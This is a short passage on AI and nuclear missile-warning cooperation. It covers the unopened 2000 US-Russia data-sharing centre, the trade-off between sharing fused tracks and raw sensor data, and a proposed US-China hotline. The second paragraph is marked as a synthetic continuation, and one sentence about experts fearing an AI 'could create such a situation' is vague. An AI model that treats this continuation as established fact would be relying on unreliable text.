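In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow that Washington had proposed for sharing missile-warning data, but it never opened. AI makes such a centre harder to design, because if each side supplied only fused tracks, it would pass its software's mistakes to the other, but supplying raw data would reveal how well its sensors worked. An acceptable compromise might be to share a list of which kinds of sensor had detected each launch, and when.

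The United States and China could start with a more limited agreement, like that of 1971, committing them to call each other about unidentified objects or interference with warning systems. Neither side would have to inspect the other's software. American and Chinese experts fear that an AI system could create such a situation. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could carry these calls only if it connected to officers on duty at all hours, since a false alarm may last just a few minutes.
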